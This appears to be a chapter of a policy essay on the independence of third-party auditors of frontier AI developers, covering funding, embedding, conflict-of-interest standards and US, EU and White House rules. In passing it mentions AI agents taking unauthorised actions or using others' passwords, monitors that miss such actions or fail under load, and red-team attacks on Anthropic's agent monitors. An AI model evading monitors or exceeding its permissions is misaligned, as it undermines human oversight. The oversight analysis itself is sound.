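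After the collapse, Congress created a public regulator for auditors and barred them from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. But a single scandal can't show which of the ties caused the harm, or how often auditors with similar ties give in to their clients. To find out, someone has to change the arrangement for some auditors but not others, and compare the results.

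### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution and report it to the environmental regulator. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

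They divided 473 plants into two groups at random. A control group of 240 plants kept the usual system. For the other 233, the researchers changed how the auditors got their work and their pay:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the auditor's measurements.
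- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The usual system was largely corrupt. Auditors in the control group reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which may be a sign that they were invented.

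Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully on plants in the reformed group, where their incentives were different but their skills and instruments were the same.

By the end of the experiment, plants in the reformed group had also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, where one standard deviation is a typical difference between plants. The average reduction was modest, but the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most reason to fear a penalty from the regulator, made the largest reductions.

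The results show that a competent auditor can still report whatever the client needs. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the results do not show how much random assignment would achieve without the re-checks, or central payment without either.

### What carries over to AI developers

The same conflict of interest arises wherever a company picks and pays its own auditor. Even if no evaluator charges a fee, an AI developer can still choose one that seems lenient. But the Gujarat arrangement would be harder to copy in AI, which has only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors.

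Suppose four organisations can audit six developers, and a public body draws one of the four at random for each developer every year. Each organisation then has a 76% chance of auditing a particular developer at least once in the next five years. The developer could not refuse the organisation drawn, so it would lose much of its power over the auditors. But the auditors would know that they were likely to meet the same people again, and that the developer was one of only a few companies where they could use their skills.

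Re-checking a sample of audits also works less well when there are few of them. If the public body re-checked 20% of six audits a year, it would examine about one and leave five unchecked. It would do better to re-check a few claims in every audit. For example, a second team could stage new unauthorised actions and compare the monitor's miss rate with the rate the first auditor found, but only if the developer had kept the same version of the agents and the monitor.

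Some conclusions are also harder to score than a smoke reading. Two careful auditors can disagree about whether a model "attempted subversion", and paying them for agreeing might only encourage each to guess what the other will say. The public body could base payment only on the measurable parts of an audit.

Paying auditors centrally is the easiest part to copy, especially since there are few AI developers to collect from. The plants' response is harder to reproduce. They cut their pollution because a regulator with real powers would read the reports. An independent report on an AI developer may change little if nobody can act on it.

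### The evaluators' own conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations, which Transluce's *Governance* page says Transluce founded and chairs. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to let evaluators into Anthropic, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out what would make such arrangements credible. More than 100 people signed the letter at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer. Its five conditions are, in short:

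1. Evaluators are independent and keep editorial control. No frontier AI company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. Developers embed several organisations with different views and expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms.
4. Developers do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators can count on funding even if they report some.
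5. Evaluators have access equivalent to that of senior employees who do comparable work.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its evaluator a flat fee. But an evaluator who expects the developer to renew the contract only after a favorable report is in much the same position as one who is paid a bonus for favorable findings. The fourth condition is meant to address this problem. It is the hardest to meet, because evaluators can be confident that a critical report won't lose them future work only if the developer doesn't control their funding.

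The letter also points to an earlier standard, *AEF-1*, which the Forum published in December 2025 for third-party evaluations in general. According to Adan and colleagues, it calls for adequate access, computing power and time, and for evaluators to be free to choose their scope, methods and how they present results. It also requires that the company being evaluated has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses potential conflicts of interest; a checklist covers particular ties.

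Evaluators wrote *AEF-1*, the test of their own independence. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce and chairs the Forum, according to NPR. Transluce is now due to carry out an assessment at OpenAI. It makes sense to involve evaluators, because they know better than most people how a developer can put pressure on them. But they have less reason to write rules that would disqualify them, much as developers have less reason to write strict safety protocols.

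### Accenture at Anthropic

In September, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as the first embedded evaluator under Amodei's pledge. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, which includes testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave in line with human values. Anthropic pays for the evaluation. The two companies have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

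The joint business group seems to breach the Forum's condition against other significant business with the developer. Read literally, the Forum's conditions rule out the fee only if it depends on the findings. But the fee does not fit well with the terms that Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* described in October, under which evaluators should be independent of the developer, for instance by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it.

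Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", CNBC reports. It said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. This is a reasonable defence of the fee, since waiting for that funding could mean having no evaluator for years. It does not explain why the first evaluator had to be a business partner. One possible reason is that few other organisations could supply enough staff quickly. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, and Anthropic is already using six of them.

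Faculty may have its own managers and professional pride, and nothing suggests that anyone has asked it to soften a finding. The arrangement mainly affects how readers should interpret its results. They have good reason to believe Faculty if it reports that a safeguard fails, because that goes against its parent company's interests, but if it reports that all is well, they should want confirmation from an auditor with less at stake.

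### METR without a fee

METR did not accept payment from OpenAI for investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The non-profit is funded by donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It easily meets the Forum's conditions on fees and ownership.

According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, developers have still given METR access and tokens (free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. OpenAI's computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation are one example. Adan and colleagues distinguish grants, which they treat as under the evaluator's control, from credits, which the provider can withdraw. By that measure, METR controls its money but depends on developers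 for access to their systems and for some of its computing.

This dependence seems to have had a small effect already, since METR admits that it worded parts of the Hugging Face report to avoid discouraging further invitations. But its work at Anthropic that autumn is evidence that it can resist the pressure. It studied the company's internal data for about 11 weeks while Anthropic was preparing to go public. In November it reported that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in its AI development. An evaluator that mainly wanted another invitation would probably have chosen milder words. The rest of the report may have bothered Anthropic less. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which worries people who fear losing control of AI but could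 please an investor.

### Bak-Coleman's criticism

In November 2026 the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman questioned whether the Forum's members are independent at all. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) maps the connections among AI companies, their investors, charities and the Forum's twelve member organisations. He writes that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has heavily funded work on catastrophic risks from AI.

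He then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had money from charities that oil investors had set up. He also uses METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who read the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He expects the objection that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that individual conduct is irrelevant because the public has to judge the structure.

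The criticism is strongest on the appearance of a conflict of interest. Many readers would want to know about a donor's stake in a developer before they trusted a favourable report. But Bak-Coleman documents connections without showing that they changed any finding, and he allows for exceptions among the members. The oil comparison also leaves out a motive. Someone who owns shares in an AI company and pays for research into whether its models could cause a catastrophe has interests on both sides, and outsiders can't easily tell how strong either is.

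Shared donors may influence the choice of questions more than the answers. If most of the money comes from people who fear that AI will escape human control, evaluators will probably study scheming before they study discrimination at work, even if no company interferes. Bak-Coleman calls claims that AI is poised to destroy humanity "crank claims", so he would presumably choose different questions. More varied funding would make the field less dependent on either view.

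### The gaps in AEF-1

People involved in the Forum responded to his post by pointing him to *AEF-1*. He read the standard and published a second criticism in December, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

Bak-Coleman's best point is about the timing of conflicts of interest. The checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found a researcher who had left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. He says the report's checklist does not mention the researcher's move.

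In another of Bak-Coleman's cases, one of METR's evaluators for the November report on Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, though METR had answered no to the checklist's question about simultaneous employment. But his evidence comes from METR's own disclosures page, where METR reported something the checklist's questions did not cover. *AEF-1* also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, which a conscientious evaluator would take to include a job offer. The gap is in the specific questions, and it would matter most with a less conscientious evaluator. One more question, covering the past few years and any current job talks, would close it.

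He is also right that the clause on control covers only the company under evaluation. A rival developer could control the evaluator without breaching that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shares. His example is Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's September letter is stricter. It says that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator, but not how large a stake counts as ownership.

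Bak-Coleman illustrates the remaining gaps with an imagined company founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves to start an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and then takes a well-paid job at the company he has just assessed. No specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this. The standard covers direct shareholdings of spouses and dependants, but no list could cover every relative, friend and donor. A broader question could reveal more, such as whether anyone close to the evaluator or funding the evaluation would gain or lose money from the result.

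Bak-Coleman is right that *AEF-1* also cannot remove evaluators' hope of future access, but no disclosure rule could, because every evaluator who wants to return has this tie to the company. In its letter, the Forum calls the conditions "not comprehensive" and asks for stronger and more enforceable standards.

### Friends in the office

Even an evaluator with no money at stake could lose her independence by working inside a company. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a badge and a desk, go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees as "almost your friends", which makes criticism difficult. Lilian Edwards, the emeritus law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

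Anthropic compares embedding to the way regulators station inspectors in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The comparison is fair, but it also supports Chiodo's warning. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report found that its staff had often been too deferential to the banks, and one person told him that the capture was visible within three weeks. Those inspectors worked for a public institution, which could move them to another bank or send them back if a bank complained, whereas an embedded AI evaluator is there at the company's invitation.

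*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when one of them had visited the factory before, and also when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. Some factories may have fixed their problems between visits, so friendship need not explain all of the difference on repeat visits.

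However, auditors learn things inside a company that they could not learn elsewhere. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about.

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments because developers change their systems so quickly that the findings of a short visit soon go out of date. Chiodo and Edwards should be most worried about auditors being continuously present. But an auditing organisation can assess a developer continuously and still replace its embedded staff regularly. It can also ask colleagues who have never met the developer's team to challenge the draft report.

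### Expertise comes with ties

The people who understand frontier AI systems best have often built them. Developers have most of the computing power and the newest models, so a researcher who wants to learn how training rewards shape a model's behaviour will learn fastest by working for one. Developers also pay their staff partly in shares. By the time she knows enough to audit the company well, she may have friends there, want to defend a former manager and hold a good part of her savings in its stock.

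Excluding everyone like her would deprive audits of recent inside knowledge. If auditors had to have been free of ties for 48 months, the period *PNAS* uses for disclosure, nobody who had worked at a developer since December 2022 could qualify in December 2026. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so the former employees who did qualify would have inside knowledge that predates almost everything they would have to examine. There would still be academics and people trained at institutes such as Britain's, but probably too few of them.

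Bak-Coleman cites a more useful rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. When they write treatment guidelines, a panellist with ties to a relevant company may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations concerned. An audit team could divide its work in the same way. A former employee of the company could explain where the monitor's logs are likely to be incomplete, and colleagues without ties could decide whether the 99% claim is false.

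This works only if the colleagues who decide have enough skill to run the crucial test themselves and notice if the former employee's explanation is wrong. Otherwise the former employee decides in practice, just as a developer's staff do when an official without technical knowledge asks them what a rule should mean.

Shares in a developer are a more serious conflict of interest than a past job there, because the audit's result can change the value of the shares but not a salary already paid. It therefore seems sensible to keep anyone who owns shares in the developer, or in a close rival, from helping to decide the audit's conclusion, and to be more lenient about a job that ended a year or two ago. Exempting shares that the auditor can't yet sell would defeat the purpose, because she is stuck with a financial interest in the result.

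### What each remedy would fix

| Remedy | What it would weaken | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy on developers | Dependence on one developer's fee | Need for access, shares, jobs, friendship |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer's power to pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | Shares, jobs, and the small choice of auditors |
| Rotation | Friendship and attachment to a long-standing client | Fees, shares, shared donors |
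| Cooling-off periods | Loyalty to a recent employer, hope of a job soon | Shares, donors, hope of a later job |
| Disclosure | Readers' ignorance of the ties | The ties themselves |
| Several auditors at once | One auditor's bias, and pressure on a single organisation | Ties that all of them share |

A levy need not be large. If teams of six worked at six developers all year, and each person cost $500,000 including salary, equipment and overheads, the total would be $18 million, or $3 million per developer. Computing for the tests would add to that total, but METR alone raised commitments of about four times as much in six months. A levy could also reduce evaluators' dependence on the donors Bak-Coleman worries about. But if each developer still chose which auditor received its share, the conflict of interest would remain, so a levy works best when auditors are also assigned to developers.

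Assigning auditors would also weaken a tie to developers that doesn't come from fees, since an auditor who does not need an invitation has less reason to soften a report in the hope of another one. The assigning body would have to match skills to tasks, because a biosecurity specialist is little use for examining agent logs. It should let a developer object only on specific grounds, such as an auditor's shares in a competitor, because a general right to object would give the choice back to the developer. The assigning body could be captured too, so it would need to publish how it made each choice.

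Rotating embedded staff helps them stay independent of the company, but some of their understanding of it is lost. An organisation could replace two of its six embedded staff every eight months, so that each person stayed for two years and four people always knew the systems. Since the Enron scandal, US law has required the partner who leads a public company's audit to hand over after five years. AI developers change much faster than most companies, so two years at one may already be a long time.

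Cooling-off periods can protect trade secrets or the independence of the audit, and the two purposes are easy to confuse. Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect trade secrets, by delaying an evaluator's move to a rival. Protecting the audit would require delaying her move to the developer she has just assessed. Barring evaluators from working for any developer for a year after an audit would cost them a great deal of money, so fewer specialists would agree to do audits. A ban on joining only the assessed developer would cost them less and remove the main temptation. Under either rule, evaluators should stop working on an assessment as soon as they start talking to the developer about a job.

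Disclosing a conflict of interest is easy, but readers may not know how much to discount an auditor's findings because of it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser, and some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they gave even more inflated advice, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Telling readers that an auditor hopes to join the developer is still better than hiding it, but removing her from the team is better than either.

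Several auditors are better than one only to the extent that their biases differ. Suppose each of two auditors has a 30% chance of playing down a serious fault. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both do so is 9%. If both are protecting their access to the same developer, it could be close to 30%. A public institute, a non-profit with its own donors and a commercial firm would be a better combination than three non-profits with the same funder. The developer must also have no power to withhold the least flattering report.

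Evaluators could improve their disclosures and rotate their staff now, without anyone's permission. A levy and independent assignment of auditors would do more to reduce the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed, but they require an authority that can collect the money and send auditors into companies that did not invite them.

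## Who sets the rules for auditors and checks their work?

Illinois will be the first US state to require audits of AI companies, although each company will still choose and pay its own auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* contrasts this with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make developers publish their safety practices and report serious incidents but do not require an annual audit. California has also passed two laws about auditors, and Virginia is considering licences for them. In the European Union, developers can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are meeting their duties under the AI Act. The White House Accord is a promise by six companies.

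| Instrument | Who must have an audit, and from when | Auditor's skill and independence | Access | Who gets the report | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; from 1 January 2028 | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest on either side; no fee that depends on the result | All materials reasonably necessary, without redactions | The public, a state agency and the attorney general, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
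| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (law, but audits are voluntary) | Nobody; the scheme starts on 1 January 2027, and a register of auditors is due by 1 January 2029 | The state sets requirements for expertise; auditors register | By agreement with the developer | Depends on procedures still to come | Aimed at auditors, who may not work unregistered |
| New York RAISE Act (law) | Nobody; other duties start on 1 January 2027 | None set | None | No audit report | Fines of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million, for breaking the other duties |
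| EU Code of Practice (voluntary, backed by the AI Act) | Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk; since August 2025 | Independent outside evaluators with expertise in the risk and experience of testing models | Adequate access, information, time and resources | The EU's AI Office | Orders to reduce a risk or withdraw a model; fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
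| White House Accord (voluntary) | The six signatories; since 29 September 2026 | "Independent", with no definition | None promised | A committee of the company's board | Nothing in law |
| Virginia licensing (only proposed) | Nobody | A licence from a state agency | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted | Not yet drafted |

### What Illinois will require

The bill passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification. How much auditors will verify depends on details of its text.

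The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and an auditor checks whether it has done so. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models inside the company, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them. An auditor can test a developer's promise that a monitor catches 99% of unauthorised actions, but if the developer promises only to monitor its agents, a monitor that catches half of those actions would comply. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, so an ambitious auditor has some room to criticise a vague promise.

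The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including the full versions of documents that the company published with redactions. The company may require her to read them on site and forbid her to copy them or take notes. The Act guarantees access to materials but does not mention interviews. It protects employees who tell state or federal authorities, or certain colleagues, about a serious danger, but it does not list the auditor among the people they can tell. An engineer who knows that the monitor stops reading logs under heavy load would therefore be safer reporting it to the attorney general than to the auditor.

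Under the Act's independence rules, neither the auditor nor the company it audits may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, so a court may have to decide whether the term covers a joint business like the one between Accenture and Anthropic. The Act also doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically, or people to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits.

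The auditor needs experience employing or contracting specialists in the safety of frontier models. No public body certifies this experience, so the developer that hires her is the first to judge her competence. She must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have developed standards by that name over decades, but AI has nothing comparable yet.

The Act also makes large developers share the state's cost of administering it. A levy like this could free auditors from depending on their clients for payment, but this one does not fund the audits. It could pay for a few technical staff to read the audit reports.

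### States that start with the auditors

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme. According to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency will direct it, and "independent verification organizations" will have to show appropriate expertise and use credible methods. An earlier version would have set up a new state commission on AI standards. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of that version, names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes this kind of verification, as the bill's source. One of Fathom's staff also helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the same small group has shaped both the main proposal for audits and one of the first laws about them.

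The second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to CalMatters. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* says that nobody may offer an AI audit without registering. The coalition is an advocacy group that supported the bill, while industry associations opposed it. A 2025 draft would also have let the public report an auditor's misconduct. The agency estimated that this version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

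Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend a licensing law, and the Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027.

Illinois's audit duty begins a year before California's register is due, so the first compulsory audits of frontier developers could come from firms that no state has registered or licensed. A register can show who is in the business and give the state a way to expel auditors, but somebody still has to read the audits to judge their quality.

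### The gap in the White House Accord

In the one-page Accord, each company promises to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all this. The outsider must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If it built its monitor to catch only large transfers of data, and the monitor does catch them, the auditor can report that it is operating as intended even while agents use passwords that aren't theirs.

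Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder were among those who came to the White House but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

The Accord's main gap, which Desai identified in Fortune in November, is that it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on its own work. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system.

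Stricter rules would send customers to Desai's assurance firm and keep out some of its competitors. But readers can easily check her criticism for themselves because the text is so short. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also found that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method.

Some of this vagueness is defensible, because methods for testing AI change every few months and should not be fixed in a page signed by a president. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the Accord allows that its steps might later become law. But other professions defined independence long ago, and the Accord could have included a sentence forbidding auditors to assess controls they had designed. The companies under audit will also decide what counts as an audit, because the Accord leaves the standards to its signatories.

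### How the United States checks its accountants

Before Enron collapsed, American accounting firms mostly checked one another through peer review. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to replace this system for auditors of listed companies. The board is a private non-profit, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, appoints its members and approves its budget and standards. Most of its money comes from fees on listed companies, so it doesn't depend on donations or the goodwill of any one auditor.

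A firm must register with the board before it can audit a listed company. The board writes the auditing standards and inspects firms to see whether they follow them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose audits to review, read the auditor's working papers, question her team and decide whether she had enough evidence for her opinion. She must keep those papers for seven years. If the work was bad enough, the board can fine the firm, ban individuals from the profession or cancel the firm's registration.

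Inspectors still find serious deficiencies in many audits. In 39% of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor didn't have enough evidence to support her opinion, down from 46% in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. The problem is probably smaller than these rates suggest, because inspectors choose many of the riskier audits, and an auditor with too little evidence may still have reached the right conclusion. The rates also don't show whether audits would be worse without the board.

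*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the US. Some worked in countries that let the PCAOB inspect local auditors, and others in countries that refused, such as China. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This suggests that auditors work more carefully when their work may be inspected, but the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide because countries that refuse inspections may differ from the others in other ways.

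The board has also had embarrassing failures. KPMG, one of the four largest firms, hired people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise the files before inspection. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In 2024 the SEC shut down a smaller firm, BF Borgers, over fraudulent audit work that affected more than 1,500 filings. The board's inspectors had already reported serious faults in BF Borgers's audits, but the firm had kept working. Politicians could also abolish the board. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to do so and give its work to the SEC, but the measure did not pass the Senate.

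### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit whose standards need final approval from the government, and it could punish auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. They hope that being outside the civil service would let it update its standards as quickly as the technology changes. They also propose that the organisations that evaluate AI set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties.

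In the monitor audit, the body might have accredited the auditor to test safeguards on agents but not to judge biological risks. A year later, its inspectors could check her files to see whether her 299 staged actions really differed from one another, whether she had reported every batch, and whether she had confirmed the alert threshold herself or copied it from the developer's report.

An AI board would have far fewer audits to review than the PCAOB, whose budget was about $400 million in 2025. If six developers each had one audit a year, it could re-examine every one. The board would have difficulty finding inspectors, who need the skills of the people they inspect and should not have worked recently for the auditor or the developer. KPMG's case shows the risk when an audit firm hires its inspectors.

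AI audits are also harder to recheck later than financial audits. A company's bank statements for 2025 will be the same in 2027, but by then an AI developer may have retired the model and changed the monitor several times. METR had this problem in the Hugging Face investigation, when it could not run the model behind most of the attacking agents. An inspector can repeat a test only if the developer has kept the system and the auditor has kept the test. Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The Act does not require anyone to keep the model, and it sets no minimum time for auditors to keep their own papers.

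The PCAOB began by adopting accountants' existing auditing standards. An AI board would have much less to start from, mainly evaluators' own documents such as *AEF-1*. It could begin with rules that do not depend on settled science, such as requiring auditors to report every batch of trials, state what they were not allowed to see, and disclose any discussions about working for the developer.

Some of this can start without legislation. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent reviews of the number and quality of audits, and to publish the results. Reviewers without legal powers would often see only redacted reports, but even those can reveal a sample that is too small. Desai points to a step by the accounting profession, a joint service from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and a company called AIUC. It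 combines an established kind of examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Buyers of AI agents may find that useful, but it is a much smaller task than auditing a frontier developer.

### What happens after a bad finding

Suppose the auditor finds that the monitor misses 3% of unauthorised actions, but the developer promised in its framework that it would miss no more than 1%. In Illinois, she would report the gap as a material deviation, explain the reason for it, and make recommendations. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report and send it to the state. The developer may redact the miss rate if publishing it would endanger security, as long as it describes the kind of information removed and why. State officials can ask for the report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted copy, so they cannot compare it with the full version.

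The attorney general can sue the developer for breaking its own framework. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the Act's threshold and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The Act gives nobody the power to make the developer repair the monitor or to block the release of a model. A court order under another law may be a more serious threat than the fine, as in California's suit against OpenAI.

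The developer may also take an easier course than repairing the monitor and rewrite its framework to promise a miss rate of no more than 3%, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could still be fined for the earlier breach, but the next auditor would find it compliant. If its agents attempt ten unauthorised actions a day, the monitor would still miss about nine a month, instead of the three that the old framework allowed. Readers of the published change could at least see that the company had lowered its standard and ask why.

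The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. If the tests reveal a serious risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would be $600 million. Because these powers come from the Act, they also cover developers that never signed the Code. But the Commission learns about a model largely from the developer's own report and any available reports from outside evaluators, and it has to decide whether a finding is worth a fight with a powerful company.

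Under the Accord, the finding goes to the committee of directors, which must ensure that the company deals with it. Directors can insist on a repair or postpone a release faster than any court could, but they also answer to the shareholders who would pay for the delay. The Accord does not require anyone to tell the public or the government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach "self-policing". If a company falsely advertised that it was keeping the Accord, the Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat that as deception, but it would first have to learn of the breach.

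New York's attorney general can seek fines from a developer that doesn't follow its published framework, much as in Illinois. But New York doesn't require an audit, so the state would have to learn about the monitor from an incident, an employee or a journalist.

### When a developer withholds evidence

A developer might prevent a bad finding by refusing to give the auditor the list of all its agent runs. In Illinois the auditor is entitled to the list if she reasonably needs it, but the Act gives her no way to enforce that right and sets no separate fine for a refusal. A developer can be fined for not having the required audit, and the attorney general might argue that an audit done without the necessary evidence doesn't count, but no court has considered that argument. The auditor can state in her report which information she saw, decline to say that the developer substantially complied,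 or resign. The developer could then look for a less demanding auditor.

In the EU, a developer that refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation risks the same 3% fine as for other breaches. This right of access belongs to the Commission and the experts it appoints. An evaluator hired by the developer still depends on her contract for access. Under the Accord, companies don't commit to giving evaluators any access, so a company that withholds something hasn't broken a commitment.

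Financial auditing has better rules for disputes between auditors and companies, and AI regulators could easily copy them. If a company withholds important evidence, its auditor can qualify her opinion or refuse to give one, and the SEC generally won't accept a listed company's yearly accounts with an opinion limited in that way. If the auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce this within four business days and say whether they had disagreed. The auditor then writes a public letter saying whether she accepts the company's version of events. An AI developer under the same rules could still replace a strict auditor, but customers and officials would know about it and could ask the outgoing auditor why.

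This rule would also make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor, which Brundage and colleagues hope to prevent with standard terms of engagement. They also want legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Without it, an auditor who warns the state about a dangerous fault might be sued for breach of confidence. If the protection covered every auditor, it would also shield careless ones from lawsuits by people their reports had misled.

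### Box-ticking and false comfort

In August 2012 RINA, an Italian inspection firm, certified the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes safety. About three weeks later a fire killed more than 250 people there, many of them trapped by locked exits and barred windows. RINA was accredited by a body that existed to check such auditors, but neither the audit nor the accreditation protected the people in the building.

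Critics of AI audits similarly fear that a report confirming that a developer has the right documents and meetings may reassure people who would otherwise have asked about the monitor. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a "checkbox exercise". The Illinois approach somewhat increases this risk because auditors mainly assess whether the developer has "substantially complied" with rules that it largely wrote itself. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming those the company selected. This would help if the company's test was weak, but not if everyone ignored the results of a good test.

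An audit can have consequences even where the state does little, if someone else acts on it. Rozenshtein and Brundage discuss insurers, investors and government buyers as sources of pressure on developers. An insurer could charge more to cover a developer whose monitor failed. Brundage and colleagues want governments to demand audits when they buy AI, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence. A developer that failed an audit might then lose a contract worth far more than Illinois's fine. This pressure works best for products on sale and is weaker for research models that the company keeps to itself.

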